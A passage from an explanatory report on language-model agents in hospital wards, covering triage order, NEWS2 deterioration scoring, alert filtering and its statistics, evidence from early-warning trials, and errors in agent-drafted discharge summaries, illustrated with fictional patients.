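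A model can give too much weight to the length of a note, too. Pokharel and colleagues list a preference for longer text among the known faults of language models used as judges. That evidence comes mostly from models grading written answers, and it is unclear how strongly the preference affects triage. It could cause real harm on a ward, because the length of a note depends partly on how busy the doctor was. Marsh's night doctor wrote four lines, and a doctor who spends the night resuscitating someone may write two about the next patient, who could be sicker than the man with a full page about his knee.

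### The cost of being twentieth

If the round takes ten minutes per patient, the team reaches the third patient after 20 minutes and the twentieth after 190. If Cole should be third and the agent places him twentieth, he waits 170 minutes longer. On a round that starts at nine, the doctors get to him at 12:10, nearly seven hours after the laboratory posted his second result. They would reach him even later if they first took the break the Royal College of Physicians recommends.

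The other 17 patients who move up the list each see a doctor ten minutes earlier, which adds up to 170 minutes. The average wait on the ward is unchanged, so a hospital that monitored only the average would see no problem.

Cole's case is an example of under-triage, which means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition requires. Staff tend to discover the opposite error, over-triage, just by doing the round. They reach the third bed, find the patient eating breakfast, and have lost some time at worst. Under-triage is harder to notice because nothing prompts anyone to look at the patient in twentieth place. If he is still well at noon, nobody will call his position an error, even if it was one. If he collapses at eleven, staff will treat him and may never consider whether he should have been higher on the list.

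A displayed order also influences people who don't know how the software produced it. Gatto and colleagues cite research showing that doctors tend to read messages in the order they appear. *Applying a Human-Centered Design to Develop a Patient Prioritization Tool* reports a test of a display for a children's emergency department, in which all the physicians and six of seven nurses understood the top of each column as the highest priority. A short explanation beside each name may not help much. According to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a medically correct explanation can accompany unsafe advice about timing. For example, the explanation "Kidney disease, potassium normal at 19:00" is accurate, but Cole is still in the wrong place on the list.

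The usual scores for ranking software have a similar weakness, since they mainly reward good choices at the top of the list. Gatto and colleagues corrected for this by also scoring the list upside down and subtracting the result, so that an urgent message at the bottom lowers the model's score. A ward could more simply have a senior nurse look at the last five patients on the list before the round starts. Without a check like this, most complaints will be about wasted visits, and a developer who responds to them will make under-triage more common.

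### How people choose, and what a worried nurse adds

Human teams also consider more than how ill each patient is. Doctors in two Norwegian hospitals, interviewed for *Hospital physicians' experiences and reflections on their work and role*, described constant pressure to discharge patients and free beds for people not yet admitted. In emergency departments, nurses often see patients with the same triage level in order of arrival, and *Coupling Wearable Devices and Decision Theory* warns that this can overlook someone who is sicker than the person ahead. But staff also keep changing the order, and *Waiting management at the emergency department* describes them moving one patient out of a treatment room because another has got worse. A list generated at 03:00 can't take into account changes in patients' conditions after that time.

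Nurses often spot deterioration before the measurements show it. Many warning systems accept a nurse's worry as grounds for escalation even when other signs don't indicate a problem (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*). *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurate that worry was on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and again if it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, they identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers confirmed 380 of them (77%). Nurses in their first year were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for their colleagues.

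The baseline risk of a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. It rose to 2.6% after a nurse gave a worry score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a 4. Most patients with these scores still stayed on the ward, but few other facts in a brief would justify moving a patient so far up the list. The figures may slightly overstate how well nurses predict deterioration, because a worried nurse usually called a doctor, and that call could itself lead to a transfer. When worry rose to 4 during a shift, doctors came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

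Some of what nurses notice is specific, such as altered mental state, laboured breathing, cold skin, and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, studied these four signs at a Californian hospital in 4,581 patients whose condition had led staff to call an emergency team. Of the patients with none of the signs, 0.4% died within 24 hours, compared with 13.5% of those with two or more. The patients studied were already very ill, so the percentages won't apply to an ordinary ward.

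The worry scores at the Mayo Clinic were on paper forms, outside the record. Nurses also write down concerns elsewhere, such as in comments beside the observations, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that colleagues rarely view them. An agent could read every one, which is an advantage over a hurried doctor.

Software can also infer nurses' worry from what they do. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that calculates an hourly risk score partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient. AMIA, the American medical informatics association, reports that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6% in a trial across two health systems. If Cole's nurse recorded her four extra visits, a system like this could detect her unease even though she never put it into words.

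### Sentinel, an agent that triages readings from home

One of the most detailed tests of a triage agent was in remote monitoring rather than on wards. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Sentinel, an agent that assesses the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. The retrospective study used 500 old readings from 340 patients, so Sentinel's answers did not affect anyone's care. AnsibleHealth, the company that built Sentinel, ran and funded the study.

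Sentinel uses Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 tools, most of them for looking up diagnoses, medicines, earlier readings and notes. It classifies each reading separately as an emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), one to monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. Six clinicians graded the same readings, with three grading each one, and the majority grade was used as the correct answer for the 467 readings that had a majority.

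Sentinel identified 23 of 24 emergencies but gave the correct level to only 45 of 80 urgent readings. Overall, it placed 105 readings (22.5%) too high and 38 (8.1%) too low. It put 12 of the 104 emergency or urgent readings in the two lower levels, where no one would have acted on them that day. Fixed thresholds, the crude method Sentinel is meant to replace, missed only two of the 104 but raised 148 false alarms, compared with Sentinel's 52.

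The clinicians' consistency is one of the few measures of how often people err at this kind of task. Any two of them agreed on a reading 59.7% of the time, and when they graded one of their own cases again, they matched their earlier answer 75.8% of the time on average. Sentinel gave the same answer in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings. More than half of its answers in that test were "not an issue", where it was most consistent. It was least consistent about "urgent", where a changed answer would most affect the order of a ward round.

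When Kim and colleagues compared each clinician with the two others who had graded the same reading, the clinicians found 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel found 39. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the clinicians worked from prepared summaries and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, less than most people would take to decide about a patient who was actually waiting.

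Two physicians then reviewed the 17 worst cases of over-triage and concluded that none was a clear error, although they could read Sentinel's reasoning while they decided. The study included no such review of the 38 readings that the agent had under-triaged.

No prospective trial of LLM ranking on inpatient wards appears to have been published by October 2026. *Prototype Development of an Ai-Integrated Patient Assignment Workflow*, by Moazzam, Kuruvilla and colleagues, describes the closest work, a prototype at UC San Diego Health. It uses Microsoft Copilot to divide the night's admissions among the day teams, which determines which doctors see a patient but not how soon. The night doctors who do this by hand dislike the task. Of the 18 who answered a survey, more than half needed over 30 minutes, none claimed perfect accuracy, and only a minority thought they got more than 75% of assignments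 right. The team has compared the prototype's lists with human ones retrospectively but has not yet tested it prospectively.

### When the patient's background changes the order

A model may also respond to facts about a patient that have no bearing on urgency. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in Nature Medicine in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different social or demographic description. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients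 described as having high incomes.

A more urgent psychiatric referral does little for someone with chest pain, and moving one patient up the queue for an irrelevant reason also moves others down. The pattern held across all nine models, though other research has found differences between systems. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less need for pain relief in women. A hospital that switches models could therefore unintentionally change who waits.

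People and paper tools are biased too. Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence of racial bias in the standard instruments used to set priorities in housing and emergency care. An agent is at least easier to test, because a hospital can change "homeless" to "lives with his wife" in a patient's notes, rerun the morning's list and see whether the order changes. The hospital would have to run each version several times, since the order can also change by chance.

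## Calculating deterioration scores and raising alerts

The team sets the order of the round once each morning, but patients can deteriorate at any hour. Between rounds, nurses rely on early-warning scores, and someone has to see the patient when a score is high. An LLM agent could report a score that ordinary software has calculated, estimate the patient's risk itself, or decide which alerts the staff see. Reporting a score is fairly safe. Overworked staff have most reason to want an agent that filters alerts, but filtering could leave a very sick patient unseen.

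### How NEWS2 works

The Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2 in 2017. A nurse takes six measurements and records whether the patient is breathing extra oxygen. Each reading is given 0 to 3 points, and the maximum total is 20. The column headings below are points.

| Reading | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 or fewer | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | 25 or more |
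| Oxygen saturation (%), scale 1 | 91 or less | 92–93 | 94–95 | 96 or more | | | |
| Oxygen saturation (%), scale 2 | 83 or less | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or 93 or more on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | 97 or more on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen | | Oxygen | | Air | | | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 or less | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 40 or less | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | 131 or more |
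| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | New confusion, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or less | | 35.1–36.0 | 36.1–38.0 | 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | |

Most patients belong on oxygen scale 1. Scale 2 is for people whose lungs don't clear carbon dioxide properly, usually because of severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Too much oxygen can make them worse, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92%. Scale 2 adds points when extra oxygen pushes the reading above that range. A qualified clinician has to make the decision to put a patient on scale 2 and record it.

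The total determines how often the nurse repeats the observations and who comes to see the patient.

| NEWS2 total | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single reading | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, who review the patient |
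| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained to treat acutely ill patients |
| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills |

### One patient, three totals

Alan Price, another fictional patient on Marsh's ward, is 69 and has a chest infection. At 10 pm he is breathing 22 times a minute, and his oxygen saturation is 90% on supplemental oxygen. His systolic pressure is 118, his pulse 96 and his temperature 37.4.

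| Reading | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 2 with new confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 breaths per minute | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturation 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On oxygen | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Systolic pressure 118 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consciousness | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Temperature 37.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **8** |

If Price has healthy lungs apart from the infection, he scores 8 and needs an emergency assessment. If he has the kind of COPD that scale 2 is meant for, 90% is within his target range, so he scores 5 and needs an urgent assessment instead. The same measurements give different scores depending on which scale applies, and somebody should have recorded that decision earlier.

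Suppose Price does belong on scale 2. His nurse selects "alert" from the menu because his eyes are open and he is talking, but types "a bit muddled" in the comment box. The software uses the menu entry and gives him a score of 5. If the confusion is new, he should score 8. The college tells staff to assume that confusion is new until somebody confirms that it isn't.

The strongest argument for involving a language model in scoring is that an agent can interpret phrases such as "a bit muddled", which ordinary software can't do much with. The agent could still get it wrong, because the phrase might describe long-standing dementia or have been pasted from an old note. It would do better to ask the nurse whether the confusion is new than to add three points on its own. The nurse can answer in ten seconds, and the software can then recalculate the score.

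### How staff manage without an agent

A deterioration score is only as recent as the last set of observations. The guidance allows up to 12 hours between sets for a patient who scores 0, but a patient who scores 5 needs a set every hour. Two patients who score 5 therefore need 24 sets during a 12-hour night, and their nurse has other patients too. If the nurse falls behind, the EHR keeps showing the old score.

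Nurses who use paper charts have to find the right band for each reading and add up the points by hand, often in the middle of the night. Electronic charts do the addition, but they can't correct for someone estimating a patient's breathing rate instead of counting it, or choosing the wrong oxygen scale.

Even a correct score helps only if somebody acts on it. In a 1990 study, 84% of patients who had a cardiac arrest had shown observable deterioration in the previous eight hours (cited in Sadanandan, 2026, *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*). Even with continuous monitoring, staff on surgical wards have taken a median of more than 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert (research cited in Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*). At a Korean university hospital, a deep-learning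 score raised an alert in 2,906 admissions. In 1,497 of them (52%), staff neither reassessed the patient nor added any treatment within 24 hours (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*).

Leaving an alert unanswered is not always a mistake. Only 31 of those 1,497 admissions led to a cardiac arrest on the ward. A nurse who knows that her patient always breathes fast may be right to carry on with the medicines round, but she would also carry on if she wrongly believed that fast breathing was normal for that patient.

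### If ordinary software does the sum

Because the NEWS2 table is fixed, a hospital can exhaustively test the software that applies it. If the agent only reports the score that this software calculates, most of the remaining risk lies in the data used to calculate it and in how the agent words the result.

If nobody records Price's breathing rate and the software treats the blank as normal, his total falls from 8 to 6 on scale 1, or from 5 to 3 on scale 2. Either way he drops below a threshold and gets a slower response or one from more junior staff. Carrying forward an afternoon reading of 18 breaths a minute has the same effect. If an agent then writes "NEWS2 3" in his overnight brief, it misleads the day team even though it copied the number correctly.

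Hospitals have no agreed way to handle missing patient data. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 models that hospitals had put into use. Some developers filled gaps with the median or mean of all patients, the median for people of the same age and sex, a fixed normal value, or an estimate from similar patients. Three teams left the gaps blank, and two didn't report what they had done.

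Choosing how to fill in a missing value means guessing why it is missing. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, built a model from records at an English hospital in Wigan. They filled in a normal result for blood tests that most patients never had, reasoning that doctors hadn't thought the tests necessary. That assumption is sensible for a specialised heart test, which was missing 92% of the time, but it would be a poor one for a breathing rate that a nurse had no time to count.

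Missing data can be a warning sign. In Boston intensive care records, Sadanandan found that deterioration followed 4.4% of the hourly samples in which at least 80% of values were missing, compared with 2.0% of samples with fewer missing values. He suggests that gaps were more common among sicker patients or later in the stay, and doesn't claim that they caused the deterioration. Still, a system that treats missing values as normal would give its most reassuring scores to the group at higher risk.

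If its designers require it, an agent can report missing observations alongside the score, which is more useful than the score alone. "NEWS2 at least 3; no breathing rate since 16:00" takes up little more space than "NEWS2 3", and the nurse can see that the breathing rate needs to be measured next.

The oxygen scale needs similar care. An agent that finds "COPD" in Price's notes may infer that he belongs on scale 2, but many people with COPD don't retain carbon dioxide and belong on scale 1. If the agent switched him wrongly, his total would fall from 8 to 5 and would no longer trigger an emergency call. The agent can usefully point out that the notes and the chosen scale seem to disagree, and leave the choice to a clinician.

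### If the agent estimates the risk itself

A few lines of code can add up NEWS2 points perfectly, so there is little reason to use a language model for it. Developers are more likely to use a model to estimate risk itself, using the notes, blood results and medicines that NEWS2 leaves out. For this to work, the model has to extract the readings correctly, respond to them sensibly and give much the same answer when nothing important has changed. Researchers have tested all three, although mostly with models that were small or already old by late 2026.

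Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, used Llama 3.3 to extract vital signs from 1,001 notes about patients entering intensive care and checked the results by hand. About 5% of the extracted values were wrong. If errors were independent, 26% of sets of six readings would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in messy notes. Many errors also wouldn't change the deterioration score. Even so, agents should take vital signs from the observation chart whenever they are recorded there.

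The main experiment tested whether models respond to the readings. The researchers changed only one vital sign in a note, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, and asked eight language models for the patient's risk of dying. The estimate should have risen when the reading became more abnormal and fallen when it became more normal. With full clinical notes, the estimates moved in the right direction 67% of the time on average, compared with about 50% by chance. When the researchers cut each note down to the vital signs and basic facts such as age, the figure rose to 88%.

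Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the other information in a long note dilutes the effect of the vital signs on the model's estimate. A pulse of 120 matters less when the note explains it, but that would justify a smaller rise in the estimate, not a fall. Medical training did not help consistently. OpenBioLLM, a model adapted for medicine, had the lowest score on full notes, at 55%. Phi4, a small general model, had the highest, at 73%, but was the least accurate of the eight at predicting who would die, so a hospital would need to test both abilities.

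This is a problem for ward agents, because their main advantage over NEWS2 is reading the whole record. A hospital could run DeVisE's test on its own agent fairly easily by raising the breathing rate in a copy of the record and checking whether the agent's risk estimate rises.

Estimates can also jump about. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measured how much a model's estimate changes over short periods. For pairs of times no more than ten minutes apart, they averaged

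change in estimated risk ÷ time between the two estimates.

A score of 0 means that the estimate never changes. One task was to predict whether a patient's potassium would exceed 7 within the hour, similar to the emergency that David Cole had in the early morning. Qwen3-32B, a language model with no special training for the task, scored 10.67, while every conventional or specially trained model scored below 0.03. For dangerously low blood sugar, Qwen scored 11.68 and the others scored below 0.03.

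Steadiness alone isn't worth much, because a model's estimates can be steady and wrong. The measure also counts a justified jump, such as one that follows a new blood result, as instability. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge this, but justified jumps can't easily explain a gap of several hundredfold between models that received the same patients' data. The same Qwen model was also the best of the six at predicting deaths in intensive care, a task in which it could read X-ray reports. Its estimates may therefore be useful once or twice a day but maddening as a continuous alarm. If the alert for Price appears at 02:10 and vanishes at 02:15, his nurse will learn to wait five minutes before responding.

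### Giving an agent a memory of rising concern

One way to calm a jumpy score is to give it a memory. Subaharan and colleagues, at a medical college in Coimbatore, India, wanted an agent to show how long concern about a patient had been building, as well as whether it had crossed a line. Each hour, a fixed formula rates the patient's stability (S), the urgency of treatment (U) and the remaining reserve, which they call control margin (C), from 0 to 1. It combines them as

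pressure to escalate = 0.4 × (1 − S) + 0.4 × U + 0.2 × (1 − C).

The agent carries on as before when the score is below 0.4, watches more closely from 0.4, and escalates at 0.6. The language model only writes a note to accompany the decision, so this tests the formula and the memory added to it, not the model's clinical judgement.

Researchers compared an agent without memory, one that averages each new value with the old ones, and one that also has a kind of momentum, so that a rising score tends to keep rising. On invented patients, the largest hourly jump in pressure averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.13 with simple averaging and 0.22 with momentum. A smoother line could help a nurse see that a patient has been getting slowly worse since midnight.

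Smoothing has a drawback, which is easy to calculate from the published equations. For a previously well patient who suddenly develops low blood pressure, low oxygen, fast breathing and confusion, the formula gives 0.76, well over the threshold.

| Design | Hourly reading at which the agent escalates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | First | None |
| Simple averaging | Fifth | 4 hours |
| Averaging with momentum | Second | 1 hour |

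Four hours is far too long to wait with a patient like that. The version with momentum does much better, but it has a flaw. It is meant to respond quickly when a patient gets worse and slowly when the patient seems to improve, so that one good reading doesn't cancel the concern. As printed, the equation uses the fast setting whenever any of the three ratings falls. One of those ratings, urgency, falls when vital signs improve, so the agent would usually respond quickly to improvement too.

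A smooth line can also be wrong throughout. If Price's lower (diastolic) blood pressure is 70, the formula gives him 0.24, because 22 breaths a minute is just inside its limit. If he is also confused, it gives him 0.32. Both scores mean carrying on as before, but NEWS2 calls for an urgent assessment in the first case and an emergency one in the second. Subaharan and colleagues chose the weights by rough judgement and do not claim that the agent escalates the right patients.

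### Why most alerts are false

Deterioration affects about 2% of hospital admissions in the United States, according to van der Vegt and colleagues, so a hospital with 500 inpatients might have 10 who are deteriorating. Suppose a score has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 8 of the 10, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it raises no alert for 441 of the 490 others. It raises false alerts for the remaining 49. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 8 out of 57, or 14%.

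Even a more specific model can raise mostly false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the score could wrongly flag only 8 of the 490 patients, which requires a specificity of 98.4%. Sadanandan's model had a specificity of 97.7% in an intensive care unit where 2.8% of hourly samples preceded deterioration. Three out of four of its alerts were false, and it found only 27% of the samples that preceded deterioration.

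NEWS2 also produces many false alerts. Joshi and colleagues found that only 16% of alerts at a score of 7 or more were true, counting an alert as true if the patient then died or went to intensive care. Some false alerts came from patients with lasting abnormalities, such as a chronically high breathing rate, who repeatedly triggered alerts without getting worse.

After enough of these, staff stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from two Duke University hospitals. They automated NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, so that the EHR displayed an alert whenever a patient's score was high. The system produced 175,357 alerts in a year, with more than 100 in 24 hours for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of all the alerts.

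### What a filter gains and loses

An agent could read the notes behind each alert and discard the alerts that seem to have a harmless explanation. Suppose it discards 24 of the 49 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the true ones.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 8 | 7 |
| False alerts | 49 | 25 |
| Precision | 14% | 22% |
| Deteriorating patients with no alert | 2 | 3 |

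Staff now get 32 alerts instead of 57, and a larger share of them justify a visit to the patient. But the number of deteriorating patients without an alert has risen by half. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how often staff respond to the remaining alerts. If they responded to half of the alerts before, they reached four of the eight deteriorating patients who triggered one. With the filter, only seven of these patients trigger an alert, so staff have to respond to more than 57% of alerts to reach more than four. That seems achievable with far fewer alerts to deal with, and it is hard to justify keeping every alert at a hospital where nurses ignore 86% of them.

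But staff don't ignore alerts at random, and this calculation is accurate only if they do. A nurse may dismiss an alert because she has just seen the patient. If she and the agent both discard the obviously harmless alerts, the filter saves her less effort than the table suggests, and the true alert the agent removes may be one she would have answered.

The filter also makes mistakes harder to notice. If a nurse ignores an alert, it stays on the screen, where a colleague can question it. If the agent discards it before anyone sees it, the patient looks like one who never triggered an alert. Even if Price's nurse does record his confusion and he scores 8, the agent could read that he has COPD, correctly note that 90% is within his target range, and suppress the alert as "known lung disease, saturation as expected", without mentioning the confusion that raised the score.

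Checking a sample of suppressed alerts helps only a little. In the example above, the agent discards 25 alerts, one of them true. A senior nurse who reviews five at random has a one in five chance of finding the patient who needed help, and by then it may be too late. It would be safer to forbid the agent to suppress alerts for a NEWS2 total of 7 or more, or a score of 3 on any single reading. The agent could move the other alerts it would have suppressed down the screen and show its reasons, so that staff can still see them. The hospital could then check what happened to those patients over the next day.

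There is little direct evidence on language models in this role. Keoliya and colleagues cite a sepsis-prediction system, built around a language model, that Shashikumar and colleagues put into prospective use in 2025, but sepsis is only one cause of deterioration. DeVisE and the stability tests examined models that estimate risk, but neither had a model decide which alerts to withhold.

Hospitals can also reduce false alerts without a language model. The Wigan model is a fairly traditional statistical model that combines vital signs, blood tests, frailty and changes over the previous 12 hours. At its red threshold, 60% of alerts were true, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more. Part of the gap comes from the choice of threshold. The developers report that a risk score of 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 total of 7, but they set the red alert at 80 to make it as precise as possible.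 They also report that the model still found a comparable share of deteriorating patients, although a stricter threshold normally misses more. The study used old records, so it did not test whether staff would have responded any better.

### Do early-warning systems save lives?

The best evidence comes from conventional scores and prediction models. None of the following studies tested an LLM agent.

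| System | Type of study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated NEWS at two Duke hospitals | Before and after, 85,322 patients | No clear change in deaths or transfers to intensive care |
| Digital early-warning score at several hospitals | Sites adopted it in stages | No change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay |
| CONCERN, based on nurses' records | Cluster-randomised trial | 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays |
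| DeepCARS, based on four vital signs | Patients whose alerts staff acted on, compared with the rest | Cardiac arrest on the ward in 1.06% against 2.07% |

At Duke, the combined rate of death and transfer to intensive care was slightly lower after the change at both hospitals, but the difference could have been due to chance. Because so many alerts were ignored, the result reflects how the hospitals delivered the score more than the score itself. A sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego sent each nurse an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Staff usually accepted them, and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Amusa and colleagues. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall.

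The CONCERN trial has the strongest design of the four. In a cluster-randomised trial, chance decides which groups of patients, such as those on one ward, get the new system, so the two sides should be similar at the start. The effect is surprisingly large for software that only displays a risk level. Amusa and colleagues call the design robust but note that other improvement work may have been going on at the same time. The system's inputs are also unusual. According to van der Vegt and colleagues, it relies entirely on information recorded by nurses, so its success doesn't show that a model based mostly on blood results would do as well.

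The Korean study is much weaker than its headline suggests. DeepCARS calculates a risk from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and raised an alert in 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. Park and colleagues then compared patients whose doctors or nurses responded within 24 hours with those who got no response. Because all of these patients had the alert, the comparison shows at most that patients did better when staff responded, not what the alert itself achieved.

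Even that is doubtful, because many patients in the group without a response came in when the hospital's rapid response team, which worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, was off duty. This group was also two years older on average and had somewhat worse scores on admission, though slightly better ones at the time of the alert. The researchers adjusted for age and admission score but had no data on other illnesses. In addition, a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would probably count as having had no response, whereas everyone in the other group had to survive long enough to get one. Several authors work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS, and the researchers registered the trial almost a year after it ended. A randomised trial at several hospitals is under way.

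Of the 70 cardiac arrests on the study's wards that year, 24 were in patients who had never reached the alert threshold. DeepCARS doesn't use oxygen saturation or consciousness, so if Price became confused and short of oxygen, it would detect this only if his other readings changed as well.

### How alerts distort the evidence about alerts

Once a hospital acts on alerts, it becomes harder to tell whether they were right. Most developers count a patient as having deteriorated if he died, went to intensive care unexpectedly or had a cardiac arrest. Suppose the alert for Price is correct, a doctor treats him at once and he recovers on the ward. The data will show an alert followed by none of those events, which looks like a false alarm. Van der Vegt and colleagues warn that this mislabelling affects both model training and evaluation.

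The distortion can also go the other way. If an alert leads a cautious doctor to send a patient who is fairly well to intensive care, the transfer counts as deterioration and the alert looks correct. The effects are large with the same 500 patients and no filter.

| What staff do after the alerts | Precision in the data | Sensitivity in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the recorded outcome | 14% | 80% |
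| Treat four deteriorating patients early, so that they recover on the ward | 7% | 67% |
| Send five patients with false alerts to intensive care as a precaution | 23% | 87% |

The score is the same in all three rows, but it appears to perform worst where it did the most good and best where it led to five unnecessary transfers. A manager who compared hospitals on these figures could easily shut down the wrong system.

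Retraining makes the problem worse. If the developers feed Price's record back into the model, it learns that a confused man with a saturation of 90% came to no harm, because the record doesn't show what would have happened without treatment. After enough such cases, the model will give similar patients lower risk scores. The alerts then stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and some of them deteriorate. A filtering agent tuned on past alerts would have the same weakness, since it would learn to discard the alerts that staff handled best.

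Deterioration scores influenced care, and therefore the data recorded about patients, before AI was introduced. The Wigan model was trained on data from patients whose nurses were already following NEWS2, and it uses the NEWS2 total as an input. Nurses also take observations more often when a score is high, so an alert changes how much data is available for the next calculation. In CONCERN, which treats frequent checks by nurses as a sign of worry, a high score could lead to more checks, which would then help keep the score high.

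Developers can reduce the distortion by recording which treatments followed each alert and by having doctors review the charts of patients who recovered. Neither method fully shows what would have happened without the alert. The most reliable way to find out is to randomly choose which wards see the alerts, while the software calculates them for every patient. On some wards, the software would then flag patients like Price without showing anyone the result. That becomes very hard to justify once staff believe the alerts work, so the best time to run such a trial is before the hospital switches the system on.

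## Drafting the discharge summary

If a draft discharge summary leaves something out and the hospital doctor doesn't notice, the GP probably won't either. The GP may not see the patient for weeks and knows little about the stay beyond what is on the page, whereas staff who get a deterioration alert can go and look at the patient.

A discharge summary includes the patient's details, diagnoses, a clinical summary, medicines, allergies and test results (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*). Researchers have mostly tested language models on the clinical summary, which American hospitals call the hospital course, and sometimes on the follow-up plan. In most of these tests the model didn't write the list of medicines to take home, so a hospital could send out a correct list with a clinical summary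 that contradicts it.

### How the Stanford agent builds a draft

Stanford's MedAgentBrief is one of the few discharge-summary agents that doctors have used for patients about to go home. In a 2025 pilot, it ran at midnight each night. According to *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract on the pilot, the agent read all the signed physician notes from the admission. It therefore missed anything a nurse or pharmacist wrote unless a doctor had repeated the point, and it missed everything from the morning of discharge.

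The model writes its first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, which cover the start and end of the stay. These two notes may contain nearly everything about a two-day stay, but in a ten-day stay most of the decisions are made between them.

The model then revises the summary once for each of the other progress notes. A ten-day stay might have eight of them. Reading one note at a time makes the model less likely to miss a fact among thousands of others, but each revision can also drop or distort something that an earlier one got right.

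After a final check for unsupported claims, the software turns the source tag on each statement into a link. The link opens a whole note, so a doctor checking a statement still has to find the relevant line. The finished text has a one-line description of the patient, a short account of the stay and a section for each medical problem. The developers limited the task to information already in the notes, which should rule out an invented blood test or referral if the model follows this restriction.

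Repeated revision does help. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compares it with pasting all the notes into one prompt, using 30 patients and three facts about each that senior physicians considered essential. With revision, the share of these facts in summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 48% to 65%, which still left out about a third. Every model in the test improved, though each took longer and cost more to run. The physicians picked the facts from the original discharge summaries, so the test couldn't detect anything that the patients' own doctors had left out.

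### A blood thinner that drops out of the story

Joan Reid, a fictional patient aged 79, takes the anticoagulant apixaban (a drug that prevents blood clots) because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital tired and anaemic. On day two, doctors find a bleeding stomach ulcer, treat it and stop the apixaban. On day three, a specialist advises restarting the drug in two weeks if the ulcer hasn't bled again. On day four Reid is well, and that day's progress note covers only her blood count and the plan to send her home.

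| Step | What the agent reads | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Admission note: "on apixaban". Day-four note: "Hb stable, home tomorrow" | The model writes "Takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat" |
| First revision | Day-two note: "ulcer clipped, apixaban stopped" | The model adds the ulcer but not the change of medicine |
| Second revision | Day-three note: "restart anticoagulation in 2/52 if no rebleed" | The model adds "no further bleeding" but not the restart |
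| Final check | The draft and its sources | Nothing changes, because the admission note supports the sentence about apixaban |

The second omission partly follows from the first. An instruction to restart a drug makes little sense next to a sentence that describes Reid as already taking it, so the model may well drop the instruction.

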